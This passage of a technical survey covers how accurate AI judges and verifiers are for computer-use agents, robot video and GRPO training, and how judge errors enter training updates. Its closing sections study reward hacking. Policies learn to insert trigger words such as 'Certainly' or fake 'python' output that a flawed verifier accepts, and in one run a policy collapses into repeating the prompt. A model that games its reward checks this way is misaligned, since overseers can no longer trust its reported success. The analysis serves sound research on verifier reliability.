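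Judges also seem to be more optimistic about longer runs. Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on OSWorld, an older desktop benchmark with a hand-written checking script for each task. The false-accept rate rose from 20% to 37% when a run went past 16 steps. They think this happened because the last five screenshots aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete. But giving judges up to 16 screenshots on OSReward produced no clear improvement, so a judge may also need to know which screenshots to look at.

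On the hard OSReward runs, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on mobile, but Sun and colleagues don't split the errors into false accepts and false rejects, so these results don't show how the lean varies by platform. On OSWorld, 88% of the judges' errors were false accepts. Some of these may be mistakes in the checking scripts, since a script that wrongly fails a good run makes a correct judge look lenient.

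More computation helped only a little. Extra thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest judge tested and 0.4 for the strongest. A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

### Training a judge to catch false successes

The more accurate judges are expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that one modest reinforcement-learning run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which would cost roughly $4,000 with Claude-Opus-4-8. They therefore trained two cheaper judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. The smaller one would cost about $68 for the same number of verdicts.

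The training had two stages. The first started with about 320,000 verdicts from strong judges, kept only the runs on which the judges almost all agreed, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models to reproduce those verdicts and the reasoning behind them. The second was a short round of GRPO on about 3,100 runs where the fine-tuned model's default verdict was wrong but some of its randomly sampled verdicts were right. Most were failed runs that the model had judged successful. A correctly formatted verdict earned a reward of 1 if it was right and 0.1 if it was wrong. Runs with mixed verdicts suit GRPO because it learns from differences in reward between samples for the same run.

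| Judge | False accepts, all runs | False rejects, all runs | J, all runs | False accepts, hard runs | False rejects, hard runs | J, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 40.1% | 1.1% | 0.59 | 85.9% | 2.3% | 0.12 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 0.73 | 42.4% | 33.7% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 25.5% | 7.6% | 0.67 | 63.1% | 16.3% | 0.21 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 0.71 | 39.9% | 31.4% | 0.29 |

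The training made both judges stricter and better at telling good runs from bad ones. The "aggressive" prompt described earlier only made judges stricter, on average. According to Sun and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from the fine-tuning, while the GRPO stage mainly reduced false accepts but increased false rejects.

OS-Shepherd-9B is still optimistic about the hard runs, and would report a success rate of about 50% when the true rate is 30%. One likely reason is that its training labels came from other judges. If all of them accept the same failed run, that run enters the training data as a success. Unanimous false accepts were common in the code-feedback experiment, so this could happen fairly often.

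### Redesigning the judge

Another approach is to change how the judge examines the evidence. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. It splits the work into several model calls:

1. A model writes scoring criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run. In earlier versions, one call wrote the criteria and scored the run, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
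2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones, so evidence from the middle of a long run isn't lost.
3. It scores the run once from the agent's text and again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots win.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as adding a product to a shopping cart when the task was only to compare delivery times.
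5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A separate score covers how well the agent worked, so an agent that hits a login wall can get full marks for its work but still fail the task.

Some of the changes also reduced false rejects. Early criteria often included things the user had never asked for, such as ticket prices and web links, which made good runs fail.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older judges on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled. The comparison with one of these, the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, is especially useful because they ran both designs with both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2:

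| Design | Model | False accepts | False rejects | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.52 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

They attribute the verifier's advantage to its design rather than to the model. That's right about overall skill, but most of the drop in false accepts comes from the model. In both designs, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered false accepts by 35 points and raised false rejects by 20. With either model, switching to the new design lowered false accepts by 9 points and false rejects by 12. So the new design reduced both kinds of error, while the model mostly determined which way the judge leaned. On OSReward, too, GPT-4o is lenient and GPT-5.2 is strict.

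The 1% figure is probably too favorable. The researchers used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, so they may have tuned it to the quirks of those runs. All 140 also came from one agent, Fara-7B. On a separate set of 106 Fara-7B runs, the false-accept rate was 8% and the false-reject rate was 31%, though there was a complication with the labels.

### When the human labels are too generous

Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled those 106 runs twice, once on their own and once after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the first set of labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that humans had called successes. Against the second set, it rejected 35%. (The 31% above is an average over three runs of the verifier, also using the second set.)

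Annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure, which moved their labels closer to the verifier's. It is unclear whether they were correcting mistakes or just deferring to a confident explanation.

At least some were real mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator accepted its answer, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent listed the services available at some UPS locations, but none of those services appeared in any screenshot. The annotator described becoming more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion", which is much the same problem Sun and colleagues found in AI judges.

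Still, these examples don't show that all 31 changes were right. Rosset and colleagues could have tested for deference by showing annotators some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons and counting how many they accepted. Without that test, the actual false-reject rate on these runs could be well above 35%.

They also found signs of generous labels in AgentRewardBench, an existing set of human-labelled web runs. An expert reviewed 30 runs that the benchmark's annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures. At least one of the 8 looks debatable. The task was to find an item whose picture was "a desktop screenshot", and the agent chose a mattress listing with a screenshot from a phone.

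If human labels are too generous, they make optimistic judges look more accurate than they are. For example, if a judge reports a 60% success rate, the labels give 50% and the true rate is 45%, the judge's signed gap is +15 points but appears to be only +10.

Error rates measured on one set of runs also may not apply to another. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge put the success rate at 74.6% for Fara-7B and 90.6% for GPT-5, while the Universal Verifier put it at 37.9% and 71.0%. Correcting the verifier's figures with its error rates from the 140 internal runs gives about 55% for Fara-7B but an impossible 104% for GPT-5. The verifier must therefore reject a smaller share of GPT-5's successes than those rates imply.

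### Robot video

Judging a robot often depends on physical details, such as whether a gripper closed around an object. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested judges on this with robot arms picking a target object out of clutter in a physics simulator. The researchers labelled 611 attempts by three robot policies, the models that control the arms, as a success or one of four kinds of failure. Each judge saw a picture of the target and eight evenly spaced frames from the attempt, and had to choose among the same five outcomes.

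Gemini 3.1 chose the right outcome 51.2% of the time and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a version for robotics, 51.6%. They look equally good until the four kinds of failure are combined:

| | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures called successes | 116 of 519 (22%) | 9 of 519 (2%) |
| Successes called failures | 15 of 92 (16%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| Reported success rate (true rate 15%) | 32% | 3% |
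| Pass/fail accuracy | 79% | 85% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Gemini 3.1's estimate of the success rate is more than twice the true rate, while the robotics model misses nearly all of the successes. The robotics model has the higher pass/fail accuracy, but only because 85% of the attempts failed. Gemini 3.1 is much better at telling successes from failures.

Its false accepts were mostly near misses. It accepted 74 of the 159 failed grasps of the correct object (47%), but only 10 of the 157 attempts on the wrong object (6%). Judges of trivia answers were similarly lenient with near misses. The prompt may have contributed, since it described a successful grasp as the gripper closing around the object. The human labels required the robot to pick the object up, so an object that slipped out of the gripper might count as a success under the prompt and a failure under the labels.

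Both models often reported contact that never happened. In 177 attempts, the gripper touched no object that it could have grasped, but Gemini 3.1 described contact in 90 of them and the robotics model in 79. These errors usually weren't optimistic, because the judges mostly went on to choose another kind of failure, such as grasping the wrong object. Gemini 3.1 called only 22 of these attempts successes, and the robotics model called none of them successes.

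The robotics model called 62 of the 92 successful attempts failed grasps, its most common mistake on successes. One possible reason is that the simulator ended each attempt as soon as it succeeded, so the final frame might show an object barely off the table. But Gemini 3.1 recognized 77 of the 92 as successes from the same frames, so the frames usually contained enough evidence to get the answer right.

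### When the simulator is optimistic too

Guru and colleagues used a physics engine, which calculates what happens when the gripper touches an object. Some newer systems replace it with a *video world model*, a learned simulator that generates the next frames of video from the robot's actions. The robot policy takes those frames as input and outputs its next action, and at the end a vision-language judge scores the generated video.

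Judging generated videos adds another way to overestimate success. If the real robot would have dropped a cup but the generated video shows it lifting the cup, even a perfect judge will call the video a success, which inflates the reported success rate.

The total error is the sum of two gaps. Call the share of generated videos that really do show a success the "shown" rate. Then

$$\text{reported}-\text{real}=\underbrace{(\text{reported}-\text{shown})}_{\text{judge's gap}}+\underbrace{(\text{shown}-\text{real})}_{\text{simulator's gap}}.$$

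Suppose a robot succeeds 30% of the time, but 50% of the simulator's generated videos show a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, the estimated success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. The simulator accounts for 20 points of the overestimate and the judge for 5.

The judge's gap depends on the success rate, so a gap measured on real videos would be wrong here. With a 30% success rate, the same judge would report 41%, a gap of 11 points rather than 5. In practice, its error rates could change too, since generated videos have glitches that real ones don't. A strict judge could also hide an optimistic simulator, because the judge's gap and the simulator's gap would have opposite signs.

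Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, built a system of this kind and were mainly worried about the simulator making policies look worse than they are. For example, a robot might pick up the right object, which then vanishes from the video. A yes/no judge would count this as the policy's failure. They instead had GPT-4o score progress from 0 to 5, with partial credit if the simulator broke down partway through. An attempt scored 4 if the breakdown came after the robot had started handling the object, and 1 if it came during the approach. The judge assessed progress using two fixed cameras. It used the camera on the robot's wrist, where glitches were most common, only to spot simulator errors.

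The resulting scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots, and the rankings were nearly the same. Rank correlation was 0.970 with the full method, 0.922 with yes/no scoring and 0.862 when the judge also used the wrist camera to assess success. With only eight policies, these differences amount to a few changes of position in the ranking.

The high correlation is good evidence that the system can rank policies, but it doesn't show that the scores are free of optimism. Adding 20 points to every policy's score would leave the correlation at 0.989. Jeon and colleagues also got a high correlation (0.944) with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, but that isn't much evidence against optimism either, because both models were lenient on OSReward and could be lenient here too.

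The scoring method could add some optimism, because the judge scores the two halves of each video separately and keeps the higher score. This gives a policy credit for succeeding in either half, but it also gives the judge two chances to wrongly accept a failure. If the judge made that mistake 10% of the time in each half, independently, it would wrongly accept 19% of failed attempts.

To separate the two gaps, people could label what happens in a sample of the generated videos. The difference between the judge's verdicts and these labels is the judge's gap. The difference between the labels and the outcomes of real attempts by the same policy from the same starting scenes is the simulator's gap.

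Researchers can also test the simulator without a judge by feeding it recorded actions from real failed attempts. If people watching the generated videos see successes, the simulator invented them. Jeon and colleagues replayed the actions from 256 real attempts, but they measured how closely the generated images matched the real ones, not whether the outcomes matched. A video could score well on image similarity and still show the wrong outcome, since a firm grip and a near miss may differ by only a few pixels.

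## How does a judge's error enter the training update?

GRPO compares each attempt with other attempts at the same prompt, so if a judge is equally generous to all of them, the generosity cancels out. Random errors mainly weaken the contrast between good and bad attempts, by a factor of J. Whether the errors are generous or harsh can still matter, because it affects how often the judge gives a whole group the same verdict and how strongly GRPO weights a single verdict that differs from the rest. In experiments with random errors, though, this effect is usually small and doesn't always favor the same kind of judge.

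### Why a uniform lean cancels

Suppose a judge's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Let $r^*$ be the true reward (1 or 0), $\tilde r$ the judge's reward, $a$ the false-accept rate and $b$ the false-reject rate. A wrong attempt gets a 1 with probability $a$, and a correct one gets a 1 with probability $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*=a+J\,r^*.$$

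If the policy gets a fraction $s$ of its attempts at the prompt right, the average judge reward is $a+Js$. Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, gives

$$(a+J\,r^*)-(a+J\,s)=J\,(r^*-s).$$

The constant $a$ has gone. What remains is the signal from a perfect judge, multiplied by J.

Judges A and B from the first section both have a J of 0.6. When half the attempts are good, judge A gives good attempts 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3, for a mean of 0.6. Judge B gives them 0.7 and 0.1, for a mean of 0.4. With either judge, good attempts score on average 0.3 above the mean and bad ones 0.3 below it, compared with 0.5 for a perfect judge. Training therefore pushes the policy equally hard with either judge, even though they report very different success rates.

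Adding one point to every graded score also leaves the update unchanged, unless several attempts then reach the top of the scale and receive the same score.

### What dividing by the spread changes

As Gupta and Joshi note, J is the exact scaling factor only in variants such as Dr. GRPO, which skip the division by the group's standard deviation. With yes/no verdicts and large groups, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q=a+Js$ is the share of attempts that the judge accepts. The average advantage of a good attempt then exceeds that of a bad one by

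$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This brings the lean back in, since a lenient judge and a strict one accept different shares of the same work. The formula gives these gaps:

| True success rate on the prompt | Perfect judge | Judge A (lenient) | Judge B (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 1.25 |

So the strict judge gives the stronger signal on hard prompts, and the lenient judge gives the stronger signal on easy ones. With Dr. GRPO, the gap would be 0.6 for both judges in every row.

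Dividing by the spread doesn't cancel J. Random errors shrink the average difference between good and bad attempts, but the individual scores are still zeros and ones, so their spread doesn't shrink to match. Hou (2026) argues in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that J does cancel, because multiplying every score in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Hou has a stronger argument about the optimizer, Adam, which scales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a weaker signal doesn't have to mean smaller steps. But Adam can't remove the randomness that the errors add.

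### A group of eight

The formula for large groups hides what a single wrong verdict can do in a small one. With yes/no rewards, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows, the advantage of an accepted attempt is the square root of the number rejected divided by the number accepted. A rejected attempt gets minus the square root of the inverse ratio. For eight attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Judge's error | Advantages |
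|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | None | All 0 |
| 8 wrong | Accepts one | Accepted attempt +2.65, the others −0.38 |
| 8 right | None | All 0 |
| 8 right | Rejects one | Rejected attempt −2.65, the others +0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | None | Right attempt +2.65, the others −0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | Accepts one wrong attempt | Both accepted attempts +1.73, the others −0.58 |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | Rejects the right attempt | All 0 |

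False accepts therefore do the most damage on hard prompts. When all eight attempts are wrong, a perfect judge gives the policy no training signal, but one false accept pushes the policy toward a wrong output as strongly as a correct accept would push it toward the only right answer in a group.

On easy prompts, a false reject pushes the policy away from a correct output just as hard. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as a group's pass rate approaches 100% during training, the advantages of accepted attempts shrink toward zero while the few rejected attempts get increasingly negative advantages. The paper is about genuine failures, but GRPO treats false rejects the same way.

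The last row shows that false rejects can matter on hard prompts too. If the policy finds one right answer in eight attempts and the judge rejects it, the policy learns nothing from that group. This is usually less harmful than learning from a wrong answer, but the loss matters more when the policy rarely succeeds.

All-wrong groups are common. In the training runs in *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used 16 attempts per prompt, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early on and about 35% still were at the end. In a more extreme case from Hou, a small model with no worked examples in its prompt solved only 0.08% of grade-school math problems, so about 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. A judge with a 10% false-accept rate would accept at least one attempt in about 57% of all-wrong groups of eight, and the policy would then get an update based only on errors.

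If the errors are random, those updates tend to cancel. Each of the eight wrong attempts is equally likely to be the one the judge accepts, so no wrong output becomes more likely on average, though the extra randomness can slow learning or make it less stable. The updates don't cancel when the policy can learn to trigger the errors, because the judge accepts the same kind of wrong output every time.

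Saturation, where all eight attempts get the same verdict, can happen more often than it would if errors were independent, because verdicts on attempts at the same prompt tend to be wrong together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight attempts, although some of that may come from the difficulty of the prompt the attempts share.

### When learning turns into unlearning

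Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what these updates add up to over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy produces either a right or a wrong output for a prompt, and the probability of a wrong one, $p$, changes at the rate

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones, and the policy gets worse. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ makes learning slow when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

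They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. Unit tests determined whether each attempt was correct, and the researchers randomly flipped some of the verdicts. They measured accuracy on 594 held-out problems and averaged five runs per setting. The model solved about 12.8% before training.

| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Accuracy after training |
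|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results fit the prediction well. A verifier that wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the policy, while one with a J only slightly below zero made it collapse. J alone may not explain the size of that collapse. Rad and colleagues point out that a deteriorating policy may write longer answers, and that answers over the length limit score zero even if they were on the way to being right, which would lower the effective J further.

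Rad and colleagues also argue that a positive J affects how fast the policy learns but not how good it eventually becomes. Their experiment can't confirm this, since they stopped after two passes through the data, when the policies with noisy verifiers were still behind. The claim also depends on the training setup. Many setups include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. Training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J weakens the effect of the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the final accuracy in this case. Rad and colleagues' equations imply the same, but they left the penalty out of their experiment.

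### Which direction costs more?

The two rows with a J of 0.3 directly compare the two kinds of error. The verifier that made only false rejects led to 16.0% accuracy, and the one that made only false accepts led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues conclude that false accepts are more harmful.

They say that this supports their theory, but the result they cite implies the opposite. They calculate that late in training, the share of wrong outputs falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if there are no false rejects and only $1/t$ if there are some, where $t$ is training time. By that calculation, the verifier with only false accepts should have done better, but it did worse. The calculation applies when the policy is nearly always right, and this policy never solved more than about a fifth of the held-out problems.

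The formula for the advantage gap gives a better explanation. If every problem had the average success rate of 12.8%, the gap in a large group would be 1.56 for a strict verifier, which errs only by rejecting correct attempts, and 0.68 for a lenient one, which errs only by accepting incorrect attempts. In groups of eight, the strict verifier would reject every attempt about 73% of the time. If those groups count as zero, the gaps become 0.75 and 0.60. This estimate is rough because real problems vary in difficulty, but it predicts that the strict verifier will do modestly better early in training.

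Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tried 25 combinations of false-reject and false-accept rates, each from 5% to 50%. They trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems and recorded its best score on held-out problems, as the share of unit tests passed. Neither kind of error was consistently worse. For example, 50% false rejects with 5% false accepts gave 0.896, and swapping the rates gave 0.878. But 50% false rejects with 15% false accepts gave 0.860, and swapping those rates gave 0.886.

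This isn't evidence that direction doesn't matter, because the design couldn't have detected a difference. The errors struck whole groups. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every pass into a fail, and another decided whether to turn every fail into a pass. There are three possible results:

- Neither change happens, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and the advantages are correct.
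- Both changes happen, with probability $ab$, and every advantage has the wrong sign.
- Exactly one happens, with probability $a+b-2ab$. All attempts then get the same score, and the policy learns nothing.

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves all three probabilities unchanged. Plesner and colleagues also make this argument and say that the grid can't separate the effects of the two errors. (Attempts with no code block kept a fixed penalty, but this barely affects the symmetry.) The differences between mirror-image settings, up to 2.6 points, therefore roughly measure how much a single run varies by chance. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advising precision, meaning few false accepts, as the priority, but the revised text doesn't recommend this.

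In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that false rejects do more harm than false accepts, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues concluded. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem, flipping each verdict independently, with both error rates ranging from 0% to 50%.

Their published numbers give little support for this. They fitted a curve to the final accuracy of each model, and the curves predict the following changes relative to a perfect verifier, in percentage points:

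| Model | 30% false accepts only | 30% false rejects only | 50% false accepts only | 50% false rejects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +8.5 | +7.8 | +4.9 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −6.1 | −2.1 | −14.1 | −9.7 |

False rejects are slightly worse for the larger model, and false accepts are clearly worse for the smaller one. For the larger model, the part of the curve that depends on the error rates is close to $0.57(a+b)-(a+b)^2$. Since $a+b$ equals $1-J$, its predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on $J$.

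The predicted gains from judge errors are probably an artifact of the quadratic fit. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that a moderate rate of false accepts helps training, but their curve predicts nearly the same benefit from false rejects. If accuracy is fairly flat at low error rates and then drops steeply as J approaches zero, a quadratic fitted to it will bulge upward in between. The team ran each setting only once and warns against reading too much into the optimum at 30% false accepts.

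Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, agreed with Rad and colleagues. They trained a 1.5B Qwen model on arithmetic and found that it did worse when more of the judge's errors were false accepts. They explain that false rejects weaken the push toward right answers, while false accepts give wrong answers a positive advantage.

But Tan and colleagues held the total number of errors constant, not J. Suppose a policy gets 80% of its attempts right and the judge errs on 10% of all attempts. If all the errors are false accepts, the judge accepts half of the wrong attempts, and J is 0.5. If they are all false rejects, the judge rejects only one in eight correct attempts, and J is 0.875. So false accepts could look worse in this experiment just because they lowered J more once the policy was mostly succeeding.

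The experiments that applied equal rates compare as follows:

| Experiment | How the errors struck | Runs per setting | More harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Python | Each attempt | 5 | False accepts, by 1.4 points at 70% |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 1.5B, GSM8K | Each attempt | 1 | False rejects, by 0.7 points at 30% (fitted) |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 0.5B, GSM8K | Each attempt | 1 | False accepts, by 4.0 points at 30% (fitted) |
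| Plesner and colleagues, Python | Whole groups | 1 | The design can't show one |

For random errors, direction matters less than J, and the effect of direction is inconsistent. Difficulty may explain some of the inconsistency. Rad and colleagues' policy failed most of its problems, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues' smaller model was much weaker than the larger one, so more of the prompts were hard for both, and false accepts should do more harm on hard prompts. Nobody has tested this directly. One test would be to train the same model on easy and hard problems separately, keeping J fixed and changing only the direction of the errors.

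### How much random error can training tolerate?

Training tolerated quite a lot of judge error in most of these experiments. Hou trained a 1B model on GSM8K and flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts in both directions. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 42.1% in one run and 45.9% in another, compared with 44.4% with a perfect verifier. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, measured on a different set of problems and partway through training.

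The same errors did much more damage when Hou used the verifier to pick the best of 32 answers. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, but flipping 10% of the verdicts cut this to 53.1%. A single false accept can decide which answer the user gets, whereas random errors in training can cancel out over thousands of verdicts.

Plesner and colleagues also found that training tolerated a high rate of error when they flipped the verdicts of whole groups. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was within one point of the clean result (0.890) with up to 20% of groups flipped, and about two points lower at 30%. Those differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score dropped from 0.900 to 0.817 with 40% of groups flipped, and to 0.599 with 50%. Even 0.599 was above the untrained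 model's 0.487, probably in part because the penalty for omitting a code block stayed reliable.

Errors that flip single attempts seem to be more harmful than errors that flip whole groups. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with 10% of individual attempts flipped and 0.891 with 10% of whole groups flipped, though the first figure comes from only two runs. This may be because flipping all eight scores in an all-wrong group leaves them equal, so there is still no update, while flipping only one creates a large update in a random direction.

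More attempts per problem can make up for some of the noise. In a further test by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the 1.5B model did better with 64 attempts and 30% of verdicts flipped than with four attempts and a perfect verifier. But the noisy setup used 16 times as many attempts, and when the number of attempts was the same, noisy verifiers usually still gave worse results than the perfect one.

The tolerance for errors also varies between models and training setups. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning at that level, where J is 0.4. They also report that random errors lowered the scores of El Mansouri and colleagues' policies by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a KL penalty but no *clipping*,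 a limit on how much one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

A real judge with the same error rates may not be as harmless. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30B judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the clean result. With a 4B judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing tests, but the 4B judge's approvals were less reliable. The researchers did only one run with each judge and didn't identify what the policy had learned to do. Still, random errors can't explain why the 4B judge's scores rose as the policy's work got worse.

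## What does a policy learn from an optimistic judge?

When a judge accepts a wrong output, training makes that output more likely, just as it would a correct one. If the error was random, the policy has no pattern to learn. But if the judge accepts every wrong output of a certain kind, the policy produces more of them, gets rewarded for them, and then produces still more. The judge's false-accept rate rises as a result, even though the judge hasn't changed.

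For example, suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs are correct, 4% are wrong but contain a phrase that the judge always accepts, and 76% are wrong in ways that it always rejects. Suppose also that training repeatedly doubles the odds of accepted outputs relative to rejected ones:

| | Before training | After five doublings | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 76% | 83% |
| Wrong but accepted | 4% | 15% | 17% |
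| Wrong and rejected | 76% | 9% | 0% |
| Reported success rate | 24% | 91% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | 5% | 63% | 100% |

The policy gets much better, but the judge eventually accepts all of its remaining mistakes. Every attempt then gets the same score, so learning stops with 17% of the outputs still wrong.

In this example, the policy always produces five correct outputs for each wrongly accepted one, because training treats the two alike. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this fixed ratio as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way* and note that it would hold on each prompt if training with a KL penalty reached its exact optimum. Real training can shift the ratio in either direction, so the outcome can be much better or much worse than in the table.

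### Near-misses, "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding false accepts to a perfect checker. Their policies solved arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts per problem, for 500 training steps. They then measured true accuracy on 500 new problems:

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
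| A random half of them | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Policy before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The policy plateaued when the judge accepted near-misses. The false-accept rate reached almost 100% by about step 50, so nearly every attempt passed and the policy had little to learn from in the remaining 450 steps. Its performance didn't get worse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't conflict with getting it exactly right.

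Training with a judge that accepted "Certainly" also led to a plateau. The policy learned to open with the word and then usually solved the problem correctly. The Qwen policy stopped becoming more reliable, but it could still solve 90.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker. Its rise in accuracy from 20.6% to 64.3% may overstate what it learned, since the untrained model reaches 53.3% when it samples its answers less randomly.

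With "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an arbitrary number as the program's output. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, one response gave about −33.05. The verifier accepted it, so the policy got full reward for an approach that almost never gave the right answer.

### Why one word is worse than another

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from the kind of answer each word usually appears in. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$, where a trigger is any feature that makes the verifier accept a wrong answer:

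$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the group-relative advantage that output $y$ would get from the perfect checker. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than other attempts at the same problem, and a negative value means they tend to be worse.

They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. These four runs show the pattern:

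| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread alongside correct working and led to plateaus. The harmful phrases had a negative conditional advantage and were common from the start. One of them, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was less common, and the policy stopped using it.

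It is a bit surprising that "let me verify" disappeared, since the verifier accepted every output that contained it. Egashira and colleagues say that the true reward didn't reinforce it, but the policy never saw the true reward. A result from Li and colleagues suggests an explanation. If two outputs to the same prompt earn the same reward, ordinary policy-gradient training favors whichever is already more common:

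$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\;\propto\;(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two outputs and $V$ is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. A rare trigger can therefore lose out to correct answers that don't use it. The policy may also have learned from similar answers without the exact phrase, which the verifier would have rejected when they were wrong.

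The researchers did only one run per phrase, and 18 runs stopped before the planned 300 steps, so the boundary between "rare" and "common" is uncertain.

### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

In these experiments, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted at the start didn't show how much damage training would do:

- Accepting answers within 100% of the right value, not just within 10%, lets more wrong answers through, but it lowered final accuracy by only another 2 to 4 points.
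- Accepting near-misses only on one side of the right value led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule accepts fewer wrong answers, but it probably teaches the policy to consistently guess too high or too low.
- Training could collapse completely even when the false-accept rate was very low at the start.

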